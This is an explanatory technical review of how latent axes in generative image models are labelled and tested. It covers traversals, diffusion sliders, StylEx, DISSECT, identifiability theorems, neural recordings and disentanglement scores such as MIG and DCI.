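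Balakrishnan and colleagues' results differed from those of the usual method, which compares error rates across groups of real photographs. For classifiers that judge gender from a face, the usual method reported biases related to gender and skin colour, while their experiment found biases related to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. They point out that in a widely used set of portraits of parliamentarians, almost no light-skinned women have short hair. If classifiers make more mistakes on women with short hair, a comparison of these portraits can make an effect of hair length look like an effect of skin colour. If the "skin tone" edit had also changed hair length and no one had annotated that change, their experiment would have had the same problem.

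The generator has its own bias. It tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces, which human annotation only partly offset.

But annotators can only report what they notice. Adversarial examples are images altered slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. They show that a change can affect a network's output without meaning anything to a person. It therefore helps to subtract the original picture from the edited one, pixel by pixel, amplify the difference, and inspect the result. A label can also omit a change that everyone could see, which is one source of the concept leakage discussed later.

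### Sliders in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps, have largely replaced GANs for generating pictures from text. Their internal codes are much larger, and no one has found a short list of coordinates in them that behaves like the code of a β-VAE. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, construct axes for them instead, one set for each text prompt:

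1. Generate about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", with different random noise.
2. Convert each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists vary most. The directions are all at right angles to one another.
4. For each direction, train a small add-on to the diffusion model, called a slider, so that switching it on shifts the CLIP numbers of the output in that direction.

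Gandikota and colleagues then showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that accepts images, several pairs of pictures made with and without a slider. They asked it to identify the change and used its answers as the labels.

A slider supports the same kind of causal claim as a traversal, and its training adds some consistency because one slider has to work for many random starting points. But the training score measures only how closely the shift in CLIP's numbers matches the intended direction. If a slider alters something that barely affects those numbers, the score hardly changes. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that such encoders have biases and may miss culturally specific or subtle artistic concepts. A single direction in CLIP's numbers can also mix two concepts, such as a monster's colour and its posture.

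In their user studies, participants compared grids of images made with three random sliders against grids from the unmodified model. They preferred the slider images in 72.4% of comparisons for diversity, 66.0% for usefulness and 68.1% for creativity. These figures are good evidence that the sliders add variety, but they provide no evidence for the labels, because participants did not judge whether a label fitted its slider. One could test the labels by showing people new pairs of images from two sliders and asking which pair matches a given label.

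A slider's effect also depends on when it is active. A slider applied from the first denoising step can change the whole structure of the image, while one applied a few steps later leaves the structure mostly intact and makes a subtler edit. A label such as "more muscular" might fit the later edit but be too narrow for the earlier one. Descriptions of a slider should therefore include the steps and strength used as well as the label.

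### Does a classifier use the property?

The outcome of the experiments so far has been a picture, but to test a classifier, one records the classifier's output. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which trains a generator for this purpose. StylEx combines an encoder with StyleGAN2, a GAN whose "style" coordinates often control single visible features. During training, the generator also receives the classifier's output for the original image, and it is penalised if the classifier responds differently to the reconstructed image. Without this penalty, the generator could leave out small details that affect the classifier's output, such as signs of disease in an image of the retina.

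A procedure called AttFind then searches for the style coordinates that most affect the classifier's output. If the classifier separates cats from dogs, AttFind takes images classified as dogs, changes each coordinate up and down, and measures how much the "cat" score rises. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images it strongly affected, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards a coordinate if raising and lowering it both increase the average score.

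The StylEx paper compares its method with an earlier one that selects coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 by how much their values differ between the two classes. It also tests AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier. In the table, "flipped" is the share of 1,000 random images whose classification changed when up to ten coordinates were edited. "Matched" is the share of correct answers in a user study. Participants saw two animations of one coordinate, then had to pick which of two more showed the same coordinate. Guessing would give 50%.

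| Classifier | Matched, earlier method | Matched, StylEx | Flipped, earlier method | Flipped, AttFind without classifier training | Flipped, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
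| Wild cat species | not reported | not reported | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Retinal disease | not reported | not reported | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For perceived gender, selecting coordinates by their measured effect raised the share of flipped classifications from 14.3% to 82.7%, even when the generator was trained without access to the classifier. A coordinate whose values differ between two classes may therefore have little influence on the classifier, which can only be discovered by changing the coordinate.

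For leaves, participants recognised the earlier method's coordinates about as well as those of StylEx, but the earlier coordinates rarely changed the classifier's decision. A change that people can recognise may therefore have little effect on the classifier. For retinal images, StylEx changed every decision, but there is no corresponding recognition score, so it is unclear how well people would recognise the changes. The developers do report that the leading retinal attributes agree with known signs of disease.

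People can match two animations without naming what changes, so the developers also asked a second group to describe each change in one to four words. They did this only for faces and for cats and dogs, which are familiar to most people. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the leading coordinate of the perceived-age classifier. All the descriptions of a coordinate shared a word for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, but for fewer than half of the earlier method's. In those two domains, then, viewers largely agreed on a word for each StylEx coordinate, and the coordinates affected the classifier.

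*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides a useful test of whether a shift in the classifier's output confirms the word used to name an axis, because the researchers know what their classifiers ought to respond to. Its generator takes an image, an axis number and a target probability, and redraws the image so that the classifier's output reaches the target. Further training terms keep the pictures realistic and close to the original. A second network predicts which axis changed from the before and after pictures, and the generator is penalised for that network's errors, so it has to make a recognisably different change for each axis.

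Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a smile classifier on a deliberately biased selection of photographs. All the smiling people had blond hair or bangs (a fringe), and all the others had dark hair and no bangs. DISSECT found two axes that raised the classifier's probability of a smile. One mainly turned the hair blond, and the other shifted it toward bangs. Anyone who named these axes after the classifier's output would call both "smile", although neither mainly changes the person's smile.

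The same experiment shows that two axes with equally strong effects on the output can be near copies of each other. A version of the generator without the second network reached its target probabilities about as well as DISSECT. The correlation between target and actual output was 0.86 for that version and 0.84 for DISSECT. A separately trained network, given the pictures, correctly identified which axis had changed in 95.0% of cases for DISSECT but only 18.7% for the other version. (The second figure can be below 50% because the network often chose neither axis.) In the published examples, both of that version's axes make the same change, which the output scores alone would not have revealed.

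With DISSECT, a shift in the classifier's output is also weak evidence that any particular word describes what an axis changes, because DISSECT is trained to produce that shift. Each position on an axis is a target probability for the classifier, so moving along a successful axis changes the output whatever else changes in the picture. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not run a user study, which they say would strengthen their findings. They also say that DISSECT does not guarantee that every axis it finds is meaningful to people.

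A shift in output shows that the classifier responds to the edit as a whole, but a label usually names only one part of the edit. Suppose an edit along one latent axis adds glasses to a face, slightly deepens the wrinkles and moves an age classifier's score by 3.0, and viewers call the axis "glasses". A researcher can copy only the glasses from the edited picture into the original and run the classifier again. If the score moves by 2.8, the label names the part of the edit that caused most of the shift. If it moves by 0.3, the classifier probably responds mostly to the wrinkles, or to a change that nobody noticed. It is also worth testing a picture with every change except the glasses, because the classifier may respond to a combination of changes, and the two effects need not add up to 3.0.

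Even if the glasses account for the whole shift, the result is evidence about the classifier, not about ageing. *Explaining in Style* states that the edits change a classifier's output, which may reflect biases from its training instead of a real link between the attribute and the category. For example, a classifier could treat glasses as a sign of age only because the older people in its training photographs happened to wear them.

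## Does training without labels find the axes people would name?

A traversal tests an axis that a trained model already has but does not explain why training produced that axis instead of another. If training on unlabelled images reliably led to one axis for size and another for hue, a researcher could expect those labels to fit without first looking at any pictures. This reliability is called identifiability, which means that the data and assumptions together determine the latent factors, apart from harmless changes.

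*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines identifiability with an equation. If g is the process that turns the true factors z into an image, and f is the encoder, then f identifies the factors up to a class of transformations when f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in that class. The strictest class in common use allows only reordering and rescaling, so size and hue might appear in the code as −2 × hue and 0.5 × size. A looser class also allows each factor to be stretched unevenly along its range. Under a third, the affine class, each coordinate may be a different weighted sum of all the factors, so naming a single coordinate is unjustified.

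### Rotating size and hue

Suppose that a set of images varies in only two generative factors, the size s of a cube and the hue h of the wall behind it. Both follow a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and they are independent. Hue here covers only the stretch from green to purple, which avoids the trouble with the colour circle. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

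u = (s + h)/√2  and  v = (s − h)/√2

Each new factor has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var s − Var h) = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. So u and v are again independent standard Gaussians.

Let D be a decoder that draws the image from s and h. A second decoder, D′, first undoes the rotation and then does what D does:

D′(u, v) = D( (u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2 ) = D(s, h)

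A scene with s = 1 and h = 0 has u and v both equal to about 0.71, and D′ draws the same picture from those two numbers. Because (u, v) has the same distribution as (s, h), the two decoders produce every picture with the same probability, and they would fit any number of additional pictures equally well.

The traversals look different, however. Raising u from −1 to 1 with v fixed raises s and h by 1.41 each, so the cube grows while the wall shifts towards purple, a combined change that has no name. Any angle other than 45 degrees would give another pair of axes that fits the pictures just as well.

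### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the same problem arises far beyond Gaussians. Their theorem assumes at least two factors, which are independent and have a probability density. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f that map the range of the factors onto itself, leave their joint distribution unchanged, and make every new factor depend on every old one (at almost every point). The proof builds such a function in four steps:

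1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussians, with a matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For example, suppose a cube is at the 84th percentile of size and the wall behind it has the median hue. Step 2 turns these into the values 1 and 0, and the 45-degree rotation turns those into 0.71 and 0.71. Converting back gives the 76th percentile on both new factors. This works for any original distribution of size that has a density, whether uniform, skewed or another shape.

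A method that receives only images might find a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the original factors. The theorem shows that a second set of factors explains the same images equally well, and that the code is completely entangled with respect to that set. The method cannot determine from the images which set is the true one. Locatello and colleagues call this "perhaps unsurprising", since Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had proved a similar result in 1999. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones.

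The theorem is about arbitrary generative processes, so it leaves open the possibility that training succeeds on 3D Shapes. But it implies that success there requires an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The method must favour a particular set of axes, and for these images those axes must be the wanted ones.

### Twelve thousand models

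Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of 2018 had the right bias. They trained six of them, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven datasets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each, for a total of 12,600 combinations. All models used the same network architecture and ten coordinates. They then computed six scores that compare a code with the known factors (the next section examines such scores).

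On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores within a dataset. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. A single published set of attractive traversals may therefore be the result of a lucky seed.

With labels, one can keep the best run, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to choose one without them. Reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels showed no clear relation to the scores. The researchers also tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials when the score and the dataset both stayed the same, and in 54.9% when both changed.

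The penalties made the coordinates less correlated in codes sampled with the encoder's noise. But researchers usually use the encoder's means as the code, and in most of the methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

Later work has weakened the claim that good runs cannot be recognised without labels. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) introduced the Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which ranks a trained model by how well its axes agree with those of other runs, on the idea that well-disentangled runs tend to resemble one another while entangled ones differ in many ways. Results still depend on the seed, however. In an experiment published in 2026 and described below, β-VAEs trained on 3D Shapes scored 0.53 out of 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across ten seeds.

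### Why a β-VAE has preferred axes

In the rotation example, u and v fit the images as well as size and hue do. Training a β-VAE can still favor one pair, because the objective also depends on the encoder's noise. The encoder is diagonal, meaning that the noise in each coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. A small calculation shows how this restriction can align coordinates with factors, as Burgess and colleagues suspected.

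Suppose that errors in size spoil the reconstruction much more than errors in hue, so that at β = 1 the best spread is 0.1 for size and 0.5 for hue (invented figures). On the rotated axes, noise in either u or v disturbs size and hue equally, so the encoder can no longer store size precisely and hue loosely. Its best spread is about 0.14 on both axes, which stores hue too precisely and size not precisely enough. If the reconstruction error grows with the square of the noise, the rotated code raises the training loss by about 0.96 nats per image. Training therefore pushes the axes back towards size and hue, although the images alone do not favour those axes.

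*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows in general that a diagonal encoder, together with the random noise, forces the decoder to be locally orthogonal. This means that if one lists how much each pixel changes for a small step along one axis, does the same for another axis, and multiplies the two lists pixel by pixel, the products sum to zero. Training then selects axes much as principal component analysis does, by how strongly they change the picture, although VAEs were not designed to do this.

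The bias disappears when two factors matter equally. If size and hue both had a best spread of 0.1, the rotated axes would too, and the loss would be the same at every angle. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) notes this condition and concludes that VAEs encourage disentanglement but still need a further bias, from the model or the data.

One can test the explanation by removing the restriction. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) compares diagonal encoders on dSprites with encoders whose noise may be correlated across coordinates. Disentanglement rose with β for the diagonal encoders, and the other encoders did not show that trend. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, went further and gave a β-VAE a much more flexible encoder, with everything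 else unchanged. The new encoder can match the independent prior better, so if independence were what disentangles a code, the scores should have gone up. Averaged over ten seeds, they went down, from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes. (The score is near 1 when each coordinate helps to predict only one factor.)

This is strong evidence that the diagonal encoder matters more than the pressure for independence that the early papers emphasised. But 0.19 is a low score, so even with the bias, the dSprites codes were far from having one factor per axis. The bias favours size over a mixture of size and hue because changes in size and hue alter the pixels to different degrees. That has little to do with why people have separate words for size and hue.

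### Are nameable changes simpler?

Zhu and colleagues look for a bias that favours axes closer to the ones people would name. They hypothesise that changing an interpretable axis usually produces a perceptually simple change confined to one area of the picture, as a change of fringe affects only the upper part of a face. To encourage simple changes, their method alters one randomly chosen coordinate and trains a second network to recover the code from the pictures before and after. It weights errors on the altered coordinate more heavily than errors on the others, which pushes the generator to make each coordinate's effect easy to recognise. To keep changes local, the method lets each coordinate alter the picture only through a mask made of a few soft-edged rectangles.

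Zhu and colleagues illustrate simplicity with a rotation like the one above. A model trained on 3D Shapes had one axis for wall colour and one for floor colour. They rotated the two axes through a range of angles. At each angle, they moved along the rotated axis in small steps and added up the perceptual distance between neighbouring pictures, measured with VGG16, an image-recognition network. Rotation does not change the statistics of the code, but the summed distance had local minima exactly where the rotated axes coincided with pure wall colour and pure floor colour.

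Whether a diagonal step is perceptually longer than a step along a named axis depends on how the distances along the two axes combine. Suppose a unit step in wall colour and a unit step in floor colour each have a perceptual distance of 1. A unit step along the diagonal changes both by 0.71. If the two distances add up, the diagonal step has length 1.41, so steps along the named axes are clearly shorter. If they combine as Euclidean distance, its length is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, the same as in every other direction. Distances add up for separable dimensions but not for integral ones, so perceptual simplicity can separate the wall's colour from the floor's but may be of little help with saturation and brightness.

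The sum of distances can also be used to select models without labels. Zhu and colleagues computed it for 1,800 of the dSprites models that Locatello's group had released. Its rank correlation with a common score that uses labels was 0.44 over all models and 0.72 among models with more than four active coordinates. The correlation is lower over all models because a model that ignores some factors has fewer changes to add up, which makes its sum misleadingly low.

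However, VGG16 learned from photographs that people had sorted into categories, so human concepts influence the measurements even though nobody labels the new images. Zhu and colleagues also admit that simplicity does not settle every case. For example, a screen colour can be described by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and value, and an unsupervised model has no information about which description somebody wants.

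### Weak supervision from pairs of images

Pairs of images can show which axes to choose without anyone naming the factors. Take two pictures in which the wall has the same hue but the cube's size differs by 1. The two pictures differ by (1, 0) in the code (s, h) and by (0.71, 0.71) in the code (u, v). A training rule that lets as few coordinates as possible differ within a pair therefore rules out the rotated axes. In this kind of training, called weak supervision, someone guarantees that only one or a few factors changed but doesn't have to say which. Whitney used the same principle with batches of faces in which only one property varied.

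After their negative results, Locatello and colleagues recommended such settings, along with video, where most things stay the same from one frame to the next, and interaction, where an agent changes the scene. Later papers proved identifiability results for image pairs.

When a model trains on pairs of images, its axes depend on how the pairs were made. Pairs that differ only in hue encourage a hue axis, and pairs that differ only in the amount of red light encourage a red axis. Someone who makes pairs by hand builds a concept into the data, while video of a street supplies the physical changes that happen there one at a time. Cars on a street change distance far more often than size, so a model might separate the two better with this video than with 3D Shapes, where distance never varies.

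### Assumptions that fix the factors

Another reply to the theorem is to assume more about how factors affect an image. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, apply this to models that somebody else has already trained. They assume that the model's internal code is a linear mixture of the true factors and ask when one can undo the mixture without labels. They give four answers:

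| Method | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | factors uncorrelated, with unequal variances, and stored at right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | factors independent, at most one of them Gaussian |
| Disjoint mechanisms | each factor changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | factors have orthogonal effects on the pixels, whose relative strengths vary between images |

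ICA searches a mixture for statistically independent directions. If size and hue are uniform between −1 and 1, it can detect the 45-degree rotation because the rotated axes, u and v, are not independent. When u is at its maximum, both factors must be 1, so v must be 0. The impossibility theorem applies only if the axes can bend as well as rotate, which a linear mixture rules out.

The last two methods allow the factors to be correlated and assume that the encoder ignores image changes that no factor can cause. The extra condition on independent mechanisms excludes cases such as a model dividing the sky into "left sky" and "right sky". Leemann and colleagues point out that if both halves always affect the pixels equally strongly, "upper sky" and "lower sky" would satisfy the criterion just as well.

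On two artificial datasets, each built to satisfy one method's criterion, the method with that criterion recovered the factors perfectly (a score of 1.00) and the other failed (0.24 and 0.26). Leemann and colleagues then trained four kinds of VAE on versions of 3D Shapes in which two factors were correlated. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and correlated pair, the method based on disjoint mechanisms improved on the VAE's axes, by up to 29%. In the remaining case it made them 22% worse. For a classifier trained without such correlations, ICA scored 0.65 and disjoint mechanisms only 0.37, so the best method depends on facts about the data that are often unknown. They concede that most practical images do not strictly satisfy their conditions.

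In a network that classifies photographs of birds, one of the 30 recovered directions ran from black birds to white ones and correlated with an existing annotation for white plumage. This is encouraging, but the photographs have no recorded generative factors, so nobody can check whether the method recovered the right ones.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Simon and colleagues prove identifiability for a broader class of non-linear processes. Their main assumption is that different factors have orthogonal effects on the image. In the rotation example, a is the list of pixel changes caused by a small step in size, b is the list for a small step in hue, and a · b = 0. Steps along u and v change the pixels by (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the dot product of these is ½(|a|² − |b|²). The rotated axes therefore violate the assumption unless size and hue affect the pixels equally strongly. When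 the effects are equally strong, only the factors' distribution can distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones, which is why the proof for independent factors allows at most one Gaussian.

For dependent factors, Simon and colleagues replace independence with the requirement that every combination of values can occur. Their example is a ball on a field, whose position can be described by length and width coordinates or by distance and angle from the centre. On a football pitch, distance and angle fail the requirement because the ball can be 50 metres from the centre towards a goal but not towards the touchline. On a circular field, length and width would fail it because they cannot both be at their maximum.

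A test of the theory used 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can compute the exact probability of each data point. Ordinary flows fitted data with three, six or nine artificial factors but did not recover the factors. Flows with an added penalty for non-orthogonal effects often recovered the factors almost fully, whether the factors were dependent or independent.

Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The impossibility theorem still stands, because they exclude by assumption the rotated processes it relies on. They argue that their assumption describes concepts, and treat orthogonal influence as part of what makes a factor meaningful. However, people easily use everyday words for factors whose effects are not orthogonal. A rectangle's width and height have orthogonal effects because they move different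 edges, but its width and size do not, because widening and enlarging it both push the left and right edges outwards.

A rectangle has a width, a height and an area, but any two of these determine the third. Joshi and colleagues discuss the same situation in an electrical circuit with a resistor. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured, but two physical laws connect them, so two numbers describe the state completely. A code that contains temperature and current is as valid as one that contains all four. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and "cannot be determined from the representation alone".

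Other recent results ask for less than a separate axis for every factor:

- *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that comparing sufficiently diverse classes of images can identify hidden concepts, without assumptions about their type or about the form of the process. Where the classes differ too little, the method may still identify some of the concepts. In its examples from animal and flower photographs, the recovered factors carry labels such as "Monochrome" and "Blooming". The method needs to know which images belong to which class, so it is not free of supervision.
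- *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) accepts that full recovery is ill-posed without extra information. It shows that one can still separate groups of factors, for example those that influence two sets of measurements from those that influence only one of the sets.
- *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes the recovery of single factors from recovery in blocks. A block might contain saturation and brightness, cleanly separated from size but mixed with each other. The label "colour" would then suit the pair of axes, while "brightness" would suit neither.

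These guarantees all concern the factors that generated the data, not what people call them. A proof of identifiability can therefore show that an axis is not an artifact of the random seed without showing whether people have a name for it.

### Neurons in the macaque brain

Brain recordings offer a different kind of check. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used existing electrode recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, made while two monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The researchers trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the faces, using ten seeds for each of 40 values of β, and kept the 51 that UDR ranked as most disentangled.

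For each neuron, they predicted its firing rate from all the coordinates of a model. The alignment score is high when a single coordinate accounts for most of the prediction. The β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative, including ordinary VAEs, principal component analysis, ICA, face classifiers and a hand-built model of faces. Their score matched that of random subsets of the neurons compared with the whole set. Across all 400 models, the UDR ranking and the alignment score had a correlation of 0.96.

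The researchers applied a kind of rotation to the recorded responses, mixing them with random weights to create artificial neurons. Alignment with the β-VAE fell sharply, so the β-VAE's axes resemble those of individual neurons more than those of random mixtures. This makes it less likely that the preferred axes are a quirk of one training objective, though it does not show that the brain learns in the same way. The β-VAE's codes also contained less information than most of the alternatives, and the researchers acknowledge that its few axes cannot describe the full variety of faces.

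The same study compared the axes with human concepts as well as with neurons. It asked 300 people to label 11 axes from traversals, choosing from 16 descriptions and "none of the above". On average, 32.1% chose the most popular label, well above the 11.8% expected by chance, but about two-thirds chose something else. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across axes and exceeded 30% for six of the 11. Some of the disagreement was between related ideas, such as eye size and eye distance, or gender and hair length.

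So an axis can correspond to a neuron while people disagree about what the axis shows. The monkeys only looked at the faces and did not sort them or act on them, so the recordings cannot show that the animals use the axes as categories. The neurons are also named after the labels people gave the axes. Higgins and colleagues describe one neuron as sensitive to gender because its responses follow an axis that people most often labelled "gender". If hair also gets longer along that axis, the neuron may be responding to hair. Recording the neuron again with faces that differ only in hair length would help to show whether it is.

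## What do disentanglement scores measure?

A disentanglement score measures how closely the coordinates of a model's code correspond one to one with the recorded factors of a dataset. To calculate it, researchers encode several thousand images and compare the coordinates with the true size, hue and other factors of each image. Two scores from 2018 are still in common use, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports both.

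### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For K factors v₁ to v_K it is

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [ I(z_a; v_k) − I(z_b; v_k) ] / H(v_k)

For each factor v_k, z_a is the coordinate with the most mutual information with that factor, and z_b is the coordinate with the second most. H(v_k) is the factor's entropy, the information needed to specify its value. dSprites has six equally common sizes, so the entropy of size is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

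If one coordinate holds all 2.58 bits and no other coordinate holds any, the gap for size is 1. If a second coordinate holds a copy, the gap is 0. Subtracting the second-highest value also lowers the score for rotated axes. In the last section's rotation example, u and v hold equal information about size, so the gap is again 0.

Chen and colleagues calculated MIG from codes that include the encoder's noise. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the encoder's means instead, and sorts each coordinate's values over 10,000 images into 20 bins. MIG scores in two papers can therefore come from slightly different procedures.

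### Six sizes in shuffled order

Suppose that an encoder trained on dSprites stores the six sizes on one axis, but in a scrambled order. Size 1 is the smallest and size 6 the largest:

| Value on the axis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the sprite | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The mutual information is the entropy of size minus the uncertainty about size that remains once the axis value is known. Each axis value belongs to exactly one size, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals the entropy, 2.58 bits. If no other coordinate carries information about size, the gap is (2.58 − 0)/2.58 = 1, the same as for an axis that stores the sizes in order.

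In a traversal of this axis, the sprite would shrink from size 4 to the smallest size, jump to the largest, and then shrink again. The correlation between axis value and size is only 0.09. Mutual information does not change when the values of a variable are relabelled, so MIG measures what a coordinate retains about a factor "regardless of the parameterization". Chen and colleagues present this as a merit, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to label the axis "size", because that label implies that a higher value always means a larger object (or always a smaller one). The next section discusses this requirement, called monotonicity.

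An ordinary VAE is unlikely to learn such an axis, because its training encourages nearby codes to decode into similar pictures. The example is extreme, but it shows how little a MIG of 1 guarantees about order.

Some scores depend on the order of a factor's values along an axis. Separated attribute predictability (SAP) fits a straight line from each coordinate to a continuous factor and takes the difference between the two best fits. On the shuffled axis, the line explains less than 1% of the variance in size, so the SAP for size is near 0. But SAP also falls when an axis keeps sizes in perfect order but its relationship to size is strongly curved, and "size" might be a fair label for that axis.

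MIG can also be 1 when a single coordinate stores two factors. For example, if the three dSprites shapes are numbered 0 to 2 and the six sizes 0 to 5, a coordinate equal to 6 × shape + size has 18 values, each of which identifies both the shape and the size. If no other coordinate carries information about either factor, the gap is 1 for both. Increasing this coordinate produces squares of six increasing sizes, then ellipses, then hearts. *FAVAE* (2019) reports a similar case in training on simple data. With a large β, the information about all the factors gathered in one coordinate and MIG rose, so such runs had to be excluded from the experiments.

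### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, replace the single number with three: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They train a regressor to predict each factor from the whole code, and read off from it how important each coordinate was. Let R_ij be the importance of coordinate i for predicting factor j, with K factors and L coordinates. Then

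D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij, where P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik

C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_L Q_ij, where Q_ij = R_ij / Σ_l R_lj

- Disentanglement (D_i) is 1 if coordinate i helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall D is an average that gives more weight to the more important coordinates.
- Completeness (C_j) is 1 if a single coordinate is enough to predict factor j, and 0 if all coordinates contribute equally.
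- Informativeness is the error of the predictions, so in the original version a lower value is better.

A coordinate with 90% of its importance for size and 10% for hue has a D_i of 0.53 if size and hue are the only factors in the dataset. If the dataset has five factors, the same coordinate scores 0.80, because the formula compares it with the worst case, which is an even mixture of all five.

D is lower for the axis that mixes shape with size. Its importance is split equally between two of the five dSprites factors, which gives D_i = 0.57. However, this result depends on shape being listed as a factor. Chen and colleagues scored models on dSprites using size, rotation and the two positions, and treated shape as noise. With that list, size is the only listed factor that the axis predicts, so D_i is 1. The omission matters because models do have trouble separating shape from scale, as Kim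 and Mnih found on 3D Shapes.

The scores also depend on the choice of regressor. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and in its amounts of red, green and blue. They scored four ten-coordinate codes using both the lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

| Code | D, lasso | D, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
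|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Switching the regressor from a lasso to a random forest raised the β-VAE's disentanglement score from 0.66 to 0.90 without any change to the model. InfoGAN had the lowest error with the lasso, but both VAEs had lower errors than InfoGAN with the random forest. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* uses a third regressor, gradient-boosted trees. A DCI score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which regressor was used.

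### What a perfect score would prove

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) connects these scores to identifiability. It rescales informativeness so that 1 is best, and assumes that the code has as many coordinates as there are factors, that the predictor is smooth and invertible, and that a coordinate has zero importance only if the predictor does not use it. Under these assumptions, if all three scores are 1, the code recovers the factors up to reordering and a separate stretching of each one.

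For a factor that varies continuously, this result fixes the order of its values, because a continuous one-to-one function of a single number must either always increase or always decrease. The shuffled sizes are an exception because dSprites contains only six sizes, with none in between. A decision tree can split the axis between any two neighbouring sizes and predict every size correctly, so the shuffled axis gets perfect scores when they are computed with random forests.

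Eastwood and colleagues add a further score, explicitness, which is high if even simple predictors do well. It would partly reveal the problem. A tree that can cut the axis only once can explain 77% of the variance in size when the sizes are in order, but at most 17% in the shuffled order above. Explicitness can't replace disentanglement, though, because a linear predictor may recover all the factors perfectly even if every coordinate mixes them equally. In that case D is 0 and no coordinate should be named after a factor.

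High DCI scores are thus good evidence that a code has recovered the annotated factors on images like those in the dataset. The scores do not measure properties that nobody annotated, and the encoder may behave differently on other kinds of images. They also do not show that people understand the axes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared such scores with human understanding, and they knew of no earlier work that had done so. A later section describes their comparison.

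### One set of colours, two lists of factors

A dataset's makers also decide how to describe each property. The labels in 3D Shapes give colour as a hue, while Eastwood and Williams used the amounts of red, green and blue. A small example shows how much this decision can affect a score.

Take twelve equally common colours: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, each at full and at half brightness. (Brightness here means the strength of the strongest channel.) One model's code has a coordinate for hue and a coordinate for brightness. Another model's code has three coordinates, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Both codes specify every colour exactly, and so do both lists of factors. The MIG scores are:

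| Code | Scored against hue and brightness | Scored against red, green and blue |
|---|---|---|
| Hue, brightness | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Red, green, blue | 0.00 | 0.83 |

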